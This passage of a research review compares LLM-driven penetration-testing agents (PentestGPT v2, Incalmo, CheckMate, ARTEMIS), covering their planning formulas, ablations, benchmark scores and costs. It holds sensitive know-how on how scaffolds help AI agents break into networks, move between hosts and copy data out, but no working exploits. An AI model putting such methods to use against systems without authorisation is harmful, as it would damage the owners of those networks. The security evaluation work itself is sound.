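- E, the evidence, is the average confidence in the findings along the branch. Valid credentials or a successful break-in count as 1.0, a confirmed vulnerability with a known exploit as 0.8, a plausible hypothesis (such as a software version known to be vulnerable) as 0.5, and a service that merely exists as 0.3.
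- C, the context load, is the share of the model's context window already in use.
- S is the success rate on the branch so far. The researchers smooth it, and the standard formula for this is (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). An untried branch then starts at 0.5, and three failures in a row lower it to 0.2.

If the index is above 0.6, the agent does more reconnaissance before attacking. If it is below 0.3, the agent attacks. Between those values, the scaffold shows the model the index and its four components and asks it to choose between the two. If the index is above 0.8 after three attempts, the scaffold removes the branch from the tree.

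Suppose the agent has several branches open in the web shop. The branch for the login form looks far from the goal and rests on a plausible hypothesis, and three attempts on it have failed. The branch for the list of past orders looks close to the goal and has a confirmed flaw, and one of two attempts on it has worked.

| Term | Login form | Added to index | Past orders | Added to index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
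| H | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| TDI | | 0.61 | | 0.28 |

The agent would explore the login form further before attacking it again, and would pursue the flaw in the order list. Both decisions are close. One more failure on the order list would lower S to 0.4 and raise the index to exactly 0.30, and the model would then have to decide.

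The researchers chose the weights and thresholds by trying many combinations on 30 logs from older Hack The Box machines. The exact values hardly matter, since the subtask completion rate was 71.2% with equal weights and 73.8% with the chosen ones.

In a pilot study, the model's estimates of the remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average, but they put the paths in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.71), so the index uses only relative horizons. As a result, some branch always scores 0 on H, even if every branch is hopeless. Averaging the evidence can also undervalue a confirmed flaw. In the paper's example, a path with three weak findings (0.3, 0.5 and 0.3) and a confirmed flaw at the end (0.8) averages 0.475, slightly less than the score for a single plausible guess, although the confirmed flaw is what matters to an attacker.

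The limit of 0.8 is also hard to reach. The worst possible branch has the longest horizon (H = 1), the weakest evidence on the scale (E = 0.3) and no success (S = 0). These terms add up to 0.71, so the index exceeds 0.8 only when the context window is more than 45% full. If S is instead the smoothed success rate after exactly three failures, the window has to be more than 65% full. If the software follows the published formula, whether it gives up on a branch depends partly on how much unrelated text is in the context window.

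### How it chooses the next branch

The index says what to do on a branch, but the agent must first choose one. For this, v2 adapts a rule from Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods best known from programs that play board games. It picks the branch with the highest value of

P + √2 × √(ln N / n) − 0.5 × TDI

P is how promising the branch is, N is the number of actions the agent has taken in the whole test, and n is the number it has taken on this branch. The middle term favors neglected branches because it grows slowly while the agent works elsewhere and shrinks when the agent works on the branch. The last term penalizes difficulty.

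The model sets the initial promise. After each action, the new value is 70% of the old one plus 30% of a score for the outcome, which is 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0.1 for failure. Suppose both branches in the web shop started at 0.6. Three failures would reduce the login form's promise to 0.27, while a failure followed by a success would leave the order list's at about 0.62. After 20 actions in total, the login form's overall value would be about 1.4 and the order list's about 2.2, so the order list would rank first.

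If the next three attempts on the order list fail, its promise drops, its neglect bonus shrinks and its difficulty rises, bringing its value down to about 1.2. The login form is still at 1.4, so of the two, the agent would return to the login form. The agent makes this choice with a few lines of arithmetic, whereas in a plain loop the model would have to remember the login form and decide that it was worth another look.

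Most of that switch comes from promise and neglect, which ordinary tree search also uses. Deng and colleagues varied the size of the difficulty penalty to measure what it adds. With no penalty, the agent completed 68.4% of subtasks and backtracked 12% of the time. At the chosen strength of 0.5, it completed 73.8% and backtracked 34% of the time. At 1.0, it backtracked 51% of the time but completed only 69.8%, so more backtracking does not necessarily improve results. The 5.4-point gain at 0.5 is a somewhat optimistic estimate, because the researchers chose that setting using the same logs. The index may also have still controlled exploration and pruning when the penalty was zero, in which case the test measured only part of the index's effect.

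### What planning added

The best evidence on the contribution of planning comes from the ablation in which Deng and colleagues added components to a bare agent. The tools came first, and planning and memory followed. All versions ran GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

| Version | XBOW tasks solved | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
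| With planning | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The planning row adds the attack tree, the difficulty index and the selection rule together. The memory component stores hosts, passwords, open sessions and known flaws in a database outside the context window. When the agent works on a branch, the scaffold shows it the facts relevant to that branch and only summaries of other branches.

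Planning added nine percentage points on XBOW's short challenges, less than the tools did. On GOAD, planning and memory each added one host. This would be consistent with planning mattering more in longer attacks, but one host on one network is weak evidence. The full system reached the same four hosts in all three trials, so its total was not due to one lucky run.

The separate effects of planning and memory are less clear, because no version had the memory without the tree. If much of a plain agent's trouble comes from forgetting what it found, a database of findings alone might have produced some of the gains in the planning row. But the memory component uses the tree to decide what to show the model, so it may help little without it.

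The paper's headline result is 91% on XBOW with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 61% for the best rival system in any configuration. That 30-point gap says much less about planning. The rival systems kept their own ways of calling tools, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, so the gap includes v2's better tools and its memory as well as its planner. In the ablation, the step from 68% to 77% holds both the model and the tools constant. It also avoids relying on weak competitors. With GPT-5.2, two of the four rivals scored slightly below the bare agent. (The 91% is the best of three trials, with a mean of 89%. The 85% in the ablation is also a best of three, so the other rows probably are too.)

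The gains measured in the ablation also depend on how good the bare agent was. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, on the same 104 XBOW challenges without any security-specific additions. Using GPT-5, an older model than GPT-5.2, it solved 70 of them (67%) in each of two passes, about as many as v2 solved with its better tools. The budgets and repairs to the benchmark differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But v2's bare agent was apparently not the best that a simple loop can do, and some of the measured gains might shrink if the ablation started from a stronger one. Dhakal and colleagues recommend running this kind of baseline before crediting a score to an agent's design.

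Results on newer machines are also less favourable. Li and colleagues tested v2 on ten Hack The Box machines released between February and April 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. It completed 36.2% of the subtasks, while Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, completed 34.2%. Each gained ordinary user access to two machines but full control of none. In the v2 paper, the system took full control of 12 of the 13 older machines and completed 10 of 13 new ones during a live Hack The Box season in 2025.

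Li and colleagues attribute the difference to contamination. They say that v2's underlying agent could search the web, and that the original evaluation considered only the release dates of official solutions, although players post unofficial ones earlier. In their own runs, they told the agents not to use such solutions and checked the logs. They had an interest in the outcome because they designed a competing system, which completed 47.7% of the subtasks in the same test. The test also covers only ten machines and one model. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that the original margins would hold on unfamiliar targets, or at least that the released software achieves them.

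### How the search changed

Planning is meant to keep an agent from getting stuck. In logs from the 13 practice machines, v2 explored an average of 7.8 branches per machine, compared with 3.2 for the original PentestGPT. It backtracked 34% of the time instead of 8%, and changed course after 5.1 steps instead of 12.4. It changed course successfully 2.6 times per machine, up from 0.4. The last figure matters because an agent that switched branches at random would also score well on the other three.

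These numbers come from two different systems, not from one system with and without the planner. A system with better tools gets further into each machine, and every new foothold opens more branches, so some of the increase in branches may be a result of success rather than its cause. Two pages with the same type of flaw would also count as two branches, so more branches do not necessarily mean more kinds of attack.

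The difference in behaviour is clearer on one machine, Falafel, where both systems obtained the site's password hashes. PentestGPT tried to crack them, failed 47 times and never tried another approach. In v2, the failures raised the difficulty index, which prompted the agent to look for other ways past the login. The scaffold's document collection then supplied a description of a known weakness in how some websites compare passwords, which the agent exploited successfully. The planner got the agent to stop cracking hashes, but without the documents it might not have found an alternative.

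The extra bookkeeping does not always increase the number of model calls. On XBOW, v2 made a median of 12 calls per task, 23% fewer than the average rival, because it wasted fewer on repeated trial and error. On GOAD it made 18% more, because it explored more thoroughly. A full GOAD run took about three hours and cost $28.50.

### Novel problems and misleading failures

v2 failed on only one practice machine, PlayerTwo, which runs a game service whose communication protocol has no public documentation. The agent identified the service and created branches for probing it. After three attempts failed and the model could not estimate how many steps remained, the scaffold removed the branch. Deng and colleagues consider the removal correct under the index's rules, but the branch led to the solution.

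The index inevitably scores a path that nobody has described before much like a hopeless one, because until someone works it out, it too has a long horizon, weak evidence and a poor success rate. The model cannot estimate the distance to a goal when it does not know the route, the documents offer nothing to raise the evidence score, and early experiments on an unknown protocol mostly fail. A human expert might take the same signs as a reason to study the protocol patiently. The researchers conclude that their planner helps an agent move through known kinds of attack but not invent new ones. Its failures on three machines in the live season, one rated hard and two rated insane, also fit this conclusion.

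Decoys cause the opposite error. Some defenders set up honeypots, fake services that look vulnerable, to waste intruders' time or reveal their presence. A convincing honeypot raises the evidence score, so the index would direct the agent towards it.

The index also counts all failures equally, so a mistyped command lowers S by as much as a sound attack on a secure page. Li and colleagues found that agents often misread failures in this way and abandoned paths that would have worked. Their system, MazeRunner, has a separate reviewer, a model session that examines each failure and suggests whether to correct the attempt, find a missing prerequisite or change direction. It also stores clues separately from tasks, so a password found early remains available to any task that might need it later. MazeRunner's higher score suggests that these changes help, but the system also divides labour differently,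 and the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributes.

Structured records may also save effort. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) reports that Intentest, a system that keeps such a record outside the model, needed about 7 rounds per solved task, against about 12 for Claude Code. Claude Code solved none of the hard tasks, so its average covers only the easier ones, and the comparison probably understates the gap.

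Keeping clues separate addresses a weakness of trees. Each item in a tree has one parent, but a single discovery can matter to several branches. If the web shop's order page reveals an administrator's password, an attack on the login form, which is on a different branch, becomes more promising. Peng and colleagues list this difficulty in sharing information and the rapid growth of trees on large targets as the main drawbacks. PentestGPT v2 partly addresses the first problem by having the scaffold reconsider removed branches that needed a password when the agent finds a new one. Other systems replace the tree with a graph, in which one item can depend on several others. VulnBot uses a graph to track which subtasks must finish before others can begin, and CheckMate gives its graph to a classical planner, a conventional program that uses logic to work out the possible sequences of actions.

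## Dividing planning and execution between a language model and conventional programs

In PentestGPT v2, a formula picks the branch of the attack and a language model carries out the steps. Incalmo and CheckMate separate model and program more sharply. In Incalmo, a language model decides what to do and conventional programs do it. In CheckMate, a conventional planning program works out which steps are possible, and language models carry them out and interpret the results. Incalmo's developers thought models mainly needed other programs to handle the details of execution, while CheckMate's thought models needed help keeping to a plan.

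### Incalmo's five tasks

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built Incalmo for attacks on whole networks. They started by studying the logs of earlier systems that had failed at such attacks. The best of these was ExpertPromptShell, in which a model issues commands directly. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of its commands were irrelevant, such as attempts to guess passwords or attack services that had no weakness. Of the relevant commands, 6% to 41% were wrong in their details. The first range probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers compared the commands with their own solution and already knew the network. An attacker who doesn't know the network has to try some commands that turn out not to help.

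Tool output also filled the context. One run of 108 commands ended with 54,000 tokens, and about a fifth of them came from a single command that returned a long list of file paths.

Incalmo lets the model plan with only five tasks: scan a network, move to another host, gain higher privileges on a host, search a host for information, and copy data out of the network. The model writes short Python functions that combine these tasks, such as a loop that searches every host it controls. A program then carries out each task. To move to another host, for example, the program looks up the target's known vulnerabilities, finds a matching exploit in a library and runs it. Incalmo's developers call these programs agents, but they are not subagents in the sense used here.

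Three services support the planner and the executors. A database stores all the information the system has collected about the network. A search service uses the information collected so far to find possible routes to a target host. A command-and-control server maintains a connection to each compromised machine so that the executors can keep using it. The planner can query the first two services, so its context needs to hold only the facts it retrieves.

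The developers show how this works on a network modelled on the one that intruders broke into at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, in 2017. The test network has two web servers and 48 databases. Claude Sonnet 4 ordered a scan and took over one web server, which turned out to be a dead end. It then took over the other one, searched it, found login details for the databases and copied their data. The model wasted little effort on the dead end, because reaching it had taken only a few high-level orders.

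### Results on simulated company networks

The developers test Incalmo on their own benchmark, MHBench, which had ten networks in its first version and now has 40, with 22 to 50 hosts each. They designed ten by hand, based on real breaches and common network layouts. A program generated the other 30 by connecting hosts at random and giving them known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes, such as passwords in a readable file. The attacker has to copy sensitive data or gain full control of key machines, which the developers call critical assets, and nobody defends the networks.

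Each system had five attempts per network, with 75 minutes for each attempt. Both systems in this comparison ran Sonnet 4:

| Result | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical asset in at least one attempt | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
| At least one critical asset in every attempt | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the critical assets, over all attempts | 21 | 0 |
| All of the critical assets, over all attempts | 9 | 0 |

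The gap is far too large to be due to chance, although the headline figure of 37 is based on the most lenient of these measures. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost less than $15 in model usage.

The choice of model mattered little. Incalmo ran with ten models, from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten of the networks, and succeeded on six to nine of them with each model. On the Equifax network, Incalmo with Claude Haiku 3.5 copied the data from at least 25 databases, while ExpertPromptShell with Sonnet 4, a larger and newer model, copied a single file.

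Two ablations used the same ten networks. In one, the planner could not query the database or the route service, and it succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. The other replaced the five tasks with 19 smaller ones, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular program, and no model succeeded on any network. The smaller tasks mirror what the executors do internally, so the models had much the same operations available but could not combine them. The complete failure could also mean that one essential task was hard to use, so combining the tasks may not have been the only problem.

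### Replacing the programs with subagents

The developers also tried letting language models carry out the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the planner, and for each of the five tasks they wrote a subagent that ran on the same model. The subagents composed their own commands but could still use the services. To limit costs, each subagent had at most ten interactions per task. The developers tested this setup on three networks.

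The system obtained nothing on any of the three networks when subagents replaced all five programs. The developers then replaced one program at a time. The system succeeded on all three networks when a subagent replaced only the program for moving between hosts. Results for the other tasks varied. The developers also describe the subagents for scanning, gaining privileges and copying data as promising, but leave out the one for searching a host for information. That subagent presumably did worst, although its task sounds like the easiest. Sonnet 4 gave similar results.

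The planner, the services and the networks stayed the same, so this is unusually direct evidence that delegation fails at execution. With the same five tasks to choose from, the planner could succeed when reliable programs carried them out but failed when subagents did. D-CIPHER's lower scores with weaker executors are consistent with this.

However, this pattern can arise even if none of the subagents is very bad. Suppose an attack takes five tasks in a row, one of each kind, and a subagent completes its task half the time while a program always does. If a subagent does one task and programs do the other four, a single attempt succeeds 50% of the time, and at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time. If subagents do all five tasks, those rates fall to about 3% (0.5^5) and 15%. Subagents that look good when used one at a time can therefore be nearly useless together. The planner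 can improve the odds by ordering a failed task again, but only if the subagent reports the failure correctly.

The limit of ten interactions may also have hurt the subagents' performance, since it left them little room to notice a mistake in an exploit, find the cause and try again. Some of the failures might disappear with a higher limit. The experiment shows that these subagents could not replace the programs under this limit, but it doesn't show that language models can't do the work.

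When the executors were reliable, most remaining failures came from bad choices by the planner. In the main test, Incalmo failed on three networks because they required a second scan from inside the network after the first break-in. The planner did not seem to account for the fact that scans from different places can give different results. On other networks, it often obtained one asset and stopped without querying the route service for others it could reach. In one run, Haiku 3.5 took over the same 15 web servers twice and lost 35 minutes.

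Choosing and executing are also harder to separate than they seem, because Incalmo's task list seems to help models with both. Anthropic compared several set-ups on the Equifax network. With only a command line, Sonnet 3.5 searched the attacker's own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and gave up without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model copied the data from all 48 databases. The first run failed because the model made a bad choice at the start, and it made a better one when "scan a network" was one of five options rather than one of countless commands it could type. The substitution experiment measures only the task list's effect on execution.

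### How classical planning works

Classical planning is a branch of AI much older than language models. A classical planner works with a list of possible actions and a set of facts that describe the current situation. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it changes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current facts to a goal.

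For the practice web shop, a very small list might have three actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Map the shop | The shop's address is known | The location of a backup file is known |
| Read the backup | The location of a backup file is known | The administrator's password is known |
| Log in as administrator | The administrator's password is known | The administrator's page is open |

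The planner starts with one fact, the shop's address, and its goal is to open the administrator's page. Only logging in achieves this, and it requires the password. Reading the backup provides the password but requires the file's location, which mapping the shop provides. So the plan is to map the shop, read the backup and log in. The planner finds this plan without interacting with the shop, and the plan will work if the facts and the list of actions are correct. Even with thousands of actions, the planner keeps track of them all and of its own progress, which a language model might fail to do.

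Nobody knows in advance whether the shop has a backup file. A standard classical planner needs all the relevant facts at the start and treats every action as certain to have its listed effects. If the designer lists revealing a backup as an effect of mapping the shop, the planner will produce the three-step plan for every shop, and the second step will fail for most of them. If the designer leaves that effect out, the planner can never include reading the backup in a plan, so it will report that the goal is unreachable even for a shop where the file is in plain view. In a penetration test, most of the important preconditions are unknown at the start, and the purpose of reconnaissance is to find them out.

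Before language models, researchers applied some mathematical methods for planning under uncertainty to penetration testing. These methods generally need a model of how likely each outcome is, and CheckMate's designers consider them hard to scale to real targets.

### CheckMate

CheckMate, from December 2025, avoids the problem by leaving some of an action's effects unspecified until the action has run. After mapping the shop, for example, a language model would read the result and turn it into facts, such as the location of a backup file, and the planner would start again from the larger set of facts.

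The system has three parts. The planner keeps the facts and a list of predefined actions, many of which correspond to a single module or script in an existing security tool. The executor, a language-model agent, receives a short prompt for the chosen action. The prompt specifies the tool and the form of the command, and the planner fills in details such as the target's address, so the model can't invent them. The perceptor turns results into facts, using an ordinary program if the output has a regular format and a language model if it doesn't.

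If the planner finds a complete sequence to the goal, CheckMate follows it. Otherwise, the planner lists the actions that are currently possible, and a language model picks one. The second case is presumably more common, because the planner cannot plan past an open effect. In the web shop, it could not plan the login until the backup had been found. So a language model still makes most of the judgements about which approach looks best, as it did in the original PentestGPT. The planner keeps track of every possible action and prevents the system from repeating one.

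This also makes the system depend on the perceptor. If the model overlooks the backup file in the output, reading the backup never appears on the list. The published pseudocode only adds facts, so a fact the model misreads stays in the planner's record.

The designers tested CheckMate on Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable applications that run in containers. Each target is a single application, so the tests don't cover lateral movement. They compared CheckMate with four specialised systems, including PentestGPT, and with three general coding agents. The specialised systems did badly, but the comparison was not very fair to them because some rely on human help, which the designers kept to a minimum, and they did not all run on the same model. The most important baseline is Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, which did much better than the other existing systems.

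Claude Code's main weakness was that it would spend a long time setting up one exploit and then abandon it to look at another. On one target, a message-handling program, its first network scan failed because the command lacked administrator rights. Instead of adding them, it wrote its own scanner and tried small groups of ports before widening the search. It needed 26 steps to break in, while CheckMate needed three.

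CheckMate gained command-line access to the target in 88% of its attempts, and its designers report an improvement of more than 20% over Claude Code's success rate. On 20 targets that both systems could break into, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes, each less than half of Claude Code's figure. When each task was run three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code succeeded in all three runs on only 75% of the tasks. It makes sense to compare money and time only on targets that both systems can solve, but this leaves out the hard targets, where working through a long list of possible actions could become slow and expensive.

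In the ablation, the designers gave Claude Code two simpler aids. One version could search a database describing more than 14,000 modules, scripts and templates from security tools. Another kept a structured plan in a file and updated it after every command. Both aids could make Claude Code more efficient, but CheckMate was still the cheapest and fastest. Every version, including plain Claude Code, broke in at least once. The ablation is therefore evidence that CheckMate saves effort and gives steadier results, but it provides little evidence about whether CheckMate can break into targets that the others can't.

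### Whose knowledge is in the action list?

People wrote the action lists for both systems, so the gains may partly come from those people's knowledge, and the systems may be limited to attacks that someone anticipated.

The objection applies strongly to Incalmo. Anthropic acknowledges that the developers built some of the tools with these test networks in mind, and that an attack on real networks would require new tools. The executors, not the planner, recognise and exploit vulnerabilities. That would explain why small models did nearly as well as large ones, since the planner doesn't have to be very good if the programs handle most of the difficult steps.

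In the version with 19 smaller tasks, models that had a stock of ready-made exploits still failed everywhere, so the exploits alone were not enough. But the same objection applies to the executors, because the developers also worked out in advance how to combine small steps into a reliable procedure.

A better test would remove the language model. A simple program could run Incalmo's five tasks on every host it can reach, then repeat this from each newly compromised host until it finds nothing new. It would never stop after one asset or skip scanning from inside the network. On networks of this size, where the library contains an exploit for most of the vulnerabilities, it might match or beat the model. The developers did test Caldera, a conventional attack program, which often attacked the machine it was running on. But Caldera did not have Incalmo's tasks, so its failure doesn't show how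 a simple program would perform with them. Without that test, the result of 37 out of 40 shows that language models can plan with these tasks, but doesn't establish that a language model is necessary.

CheckMate's ablation comes closer to separating the effect of knowledge from that of planning, because the database gave Claude Code information about the same kinds of tools. Claude Code still did worse than CheckMate. But a description of a tool is less useful than a ready-made command with only a few blanks to fill in, so CheckMate's advantage may come as much from the form of the knowledge as from the planner. Separating the two would require a test in which Claude Code chooses among the predefined actions without the planner.

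Newer models can supply some of this knowledge themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) reports tests of models on nine of the Incalmo networks with only a command line. On four of them, Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat earlier models on nearly every measure, while no model obtained anything on the other five. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts on the Equifax network, where it recognised the vulnerability and wrote the exploit without help. That vulnerability is from 2017 and very well documented, so this is about the easiest case for a model's own knowledge. Anthropic nevertheless took the results as a sign that specialised toolkits become less necessary as models improve.

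Models have continued to improve since. In May 2026, Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three. These networks differ from those Incalmo was tested on, so we can't infer from the result whether such a model would still benefit from Incalmo.

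The other half of the objection, that the attacks are fixed in advance, applies to both systems, though to different degrees. Incalmo's planner is limited to five tasks, and its standard executors use only known vulnerabilities. CheckMate has far more actions and tracks all those currently possible, so its options may well include some that a model on its own would miss. But when it runs out of listed actions, it reports the target as unsolvable, even if an unlisted attack would have worked. According to He and colleagues, systems for one domain of attack often gain efficiency from restricted actions and built-in expert knowledge, but these gains are mostly limited to narrow classes of task. They classify Incalmo and CheckMate as general-purpose systems, but I expect the same limit to apply wherever a target requires an unlisted action.

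Subagents could handle cases outside such a list. Incalmo accepts a language-model executor for any of its tasks, and its developers suggest adding specialised ones for uncatalogued vulnerabilities. Programs would then handle the routine steps, and a subagent would take over where the library has no matching exploit. The substitution experiment gives some reason to think this could work, since the system still succeeded on all three networks when a subagent handled movement between hosts and programs did the rest.

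## Whether agents try a wider range of attack strategies

Fang and colleagues complained that the single agent in the one-day study stuck to one kind of attack. The researchers who then built teams, task trees and action lists have mostly reported success rates, which can rise without an agent trying anything new, for instance because its tools fail less often. There is far less evidence on whether subagents and plans lead agents to try a wider range of attacks than on whether they raise success rates.

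### Four kinds of breadth

An agent attacking the practice web shop could do more in four ways. It could make more attempts at the login form, or attack more parts of the site. It could test the login form for more classes of vulnerability. Or it could change course more readily, dropping a failing approach and taking up another. Each of these needs its own measure, and each measure can mislead:

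| Kind of breadth | What to count | What can inflate the count |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Runs, subagent calls or commands | Repeating one idea |
| Targets | Different hosts, services or pages attacked | Shallow scans of everything |
| Classes of vulnerability | Different classes tested, with or without success | Counting classes the model only mentions |
| Changes of course | Switches between approaches, and how many led to progress | Switching at random |

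Systems with many subagents nearly always make more attempts, which are easy to count. Measuring whether they try more targets is harder, because most benchmarks have only one. *CyberExplorer* (2026) puts several services into one environment, including websites with no vulnerability, so the agent has to choose where to direct its effort.

Attack classes are the hardest to count because a log contains commands, and someone has to decide which class each command belongs to. *ATLAS* (2026) automates this step by using a language model to sort an agent's commands and the target's responses into categories. A learning algorithm then turns the sorted runs into a diagram of what the agent tends to do after each kind of response. The diagrams show that some models keep producing malformed commands, which a simple count would record as extra attempts.

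An agent's reasoning is a poor guide to which strategies it tries. *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar's audit from the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes a run in which the agent named the right technique three times in forty turns and did something else each time. Branch counts, such as PentestGPT v2's, are also a poor measure of range, because a new branch may use the same class of attack as an earlier one.

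An agent that tries few strategies in any single run can still cover a wide range over several runs if it tries different ones each time. Measuring this requires pooling results across runs. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, propose a protocol that does this, scoring both repeated runs and the vulnerabilities an agent accumulates over them.

### A worked example

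Suppose a hypothetical target has one weakness, which belongs to one of five classes. An agent's first guess at the class is right 30% of the time. A try works half the time if the class is right and never otherwise, so a run with a single try succeeds 15% of the time. Five tries could be used for five runs that all make the same guess, one subagent for each class, or five runs that each guess independently.

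| Use of five tries | Different classes tried | Chance of trying the right class | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | 1 | 30% | 29% |
| One subagent per class | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| Fresh guess every time | 3.3 on average | 83% | 56% |

Runs that share a guess are all wrong together 70% of the time, and no amount of repetition helps then. When the guess is right, five tries nearly always suffice (1 − 0.5^5, or 97%), which gives 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%. In the team, exactly one subagent has the right class, and it succeeds half the time. Five fresh guesses succeed with probability 1 − 0.85^5, or 56%. (The average of 3.3 classes assumes that wrong guesses fall evenly on the other four.)

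The team tries the widest range of classes and always includes the right one, but it doesn't have the highest success rate. It tries the right class only once, while the fresh guesses include it 1.5 times on average. So a narrower search can succeed more often, even with the same budget.

The team does much better than repeated guesses. Whether it also beats fresh guesses depends on how accurate they are. If the first guess were right only 20% of the time, no better than chance, five fresh guesses would succeed 41% of the time and the team would do better. The two break even when the first guess is right about 26% of the time.

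The 56% also holds only if each new run has the same 30% chance of guessing right on every target. Suppose instead that the agent guesses right 60% of the time on half of the targets and never on the other half, perhaps because something on the page misleads every run in the same way. The average is still 30%, but five new runs succeed on 42% of targets, while the team stays at 50%. Planning a range of attacks helps most when separate runs tend to miss the same things.

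The example leaves out anything subagents learn from each other. HPTSA's manager apparently used the results of earlier runs to give a later run a narrower task, which neither a fixed team nor a set of independent runs can do.

### How alike repeated runs are

To tell which row of the table real agents resemble, researchers need to run them many times on the same target. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against a machine with three weak services: a website with a database flaw, a remote login with a guessable password, and a file server open to anyone. Each model worked alone in a simple loop of up to 25 steps.

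| Model | Most common first target | Runs that started there | Different phase sequences | Runs that exploited all three services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | File server | 82 | 98 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | File server | 63 | 69 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Website | 90 | 48 | 85 |

The table omits Claude Sonnet 4 because it ran at a higher temperature by mistake and server failures cut short 39 of its runs. All four models are small or old by current standards.

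The runs' first moves were very similar. If 90% of Gemini's runs start on the website, five independent runs will all start there about 59% of the time, so repeating the run adds little variety to the first move. Part of this similarity came from the prompt, which listed the phases of the attack with the website first. It did little harm on this machine, where every service was vulnerable, but if a target's only weak service were a different one, all five runs could waste much of their time on the website.

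The phase sequences seem to support the opposite conclusion. A phase sequence is the order in which a run moved between stages such as reconnaissance and the attack on the website, and Erdem counts each different sequence as a strategy. By this count, GPT-4o mini used 98 strategies in 100 runs. However, one extra step on the website produces a new sequence, and longer runs have more steps at which they can differ. GPT-4o mini's runs averaged 24 steps, Gemini's 16 and Qwen's 12. Erdem checked that the step limit did not create the variety, since GPT-4o mini's 56 fully successful runs also had 56 different sequences, but run length could still have contributed. All of these strategies were also ways of ordering attacks on the same three services.

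The most varied model, GPT-4o mini, was not the most successful. Erdem suggests that its variety would cover more of a target over repeated runs, but the results for single services are mixed. GPT-4o mini got into the file server in 98 runs, compared with Gemini's 85, and exploited the website in only 69, compared with Gemini's 92.

Some of the movement between services came from the scaffold, which prompted a model to move on after it had attacked one service for three steps in a row. This remedy for fixation uses far fewer resources than a team of subagents, although Erdem did not test the loop without it. The rule could not fix Qwen's main limitation, which was that in 52 runs it declared the attack finished before it had exploited all three services.

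The first move also affected which attacks the agents tried later. Qwen and GPT-4o mini usually started with the file server, which held a file of passwords, and they tried one of those passwords on the remote login in 57% and 49% of their runs, respectively. Gemini never did. The scaffold showed Gemini only its last five exchanges but showed Qwen its whole history, which may explain some of the difference. Still, an agent can try every service and miss attacks that require steps in a certain order.

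Researchers do not agree that variety between runs is desirable. The developers of PTFusion, a system covered in the survey by Peng and colleagues, score how similar an agent's reasoning is across runs of the same scenario, and the survey treats a high score as a sign of robustness. High similarity is useful to a customer who wants a repeatable test. It is less useful to someone who runs the agent five times and keeps the best result, because if one run fails, the others probably will too.

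### ARTEMIS on a university network

Parallel subagents have an obvious use on a large network, where an agent has thousands of places to look. Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI built ARTEMIS for this setting. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside ten professional penetration testers on a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts.

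ARTEMIS combines delegation with an explicit plan. Before the attack starts, it writes a long nested task list. A supervisor then works through the list and can start, question and stop any number of subagents. A separate module writes instructions for each new task, so the subagents have no fixed specialities. A triage module checks that a reported vulnerability is in scope and new, tries to reproduce it, and returns failed reports to the supervisor. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the scaffold summarises the work, clears the context and starts a new session.

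One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated its supervisor among five models from three companies, partly to increase variety, and ran its subagents on Claude Sonnet 4. Lin and colleagues ran each version once for 16 hours and scored the first ten hours, to match the professionals' time. Points depended on how severe a vulnerability was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

| Tester | Working time | Reports | Valid | Score |
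|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 10 hours scored | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 10 hours scored | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | Under 20 minutes | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Under 2 hours | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | Under 2 hours | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Each professional | About 10 hours | 3 to 13 | 3 to 13 | 25.4 to 111.4 |

The mixed version came second overall, behind one professional, and the GPT-5 version outscored five of the ten professionals. Running the mixed version for the full 16 hours cost $944, or $59 an hour, which is about what a professional earns. The GPT-5 version cost $291, or $18 an hour.

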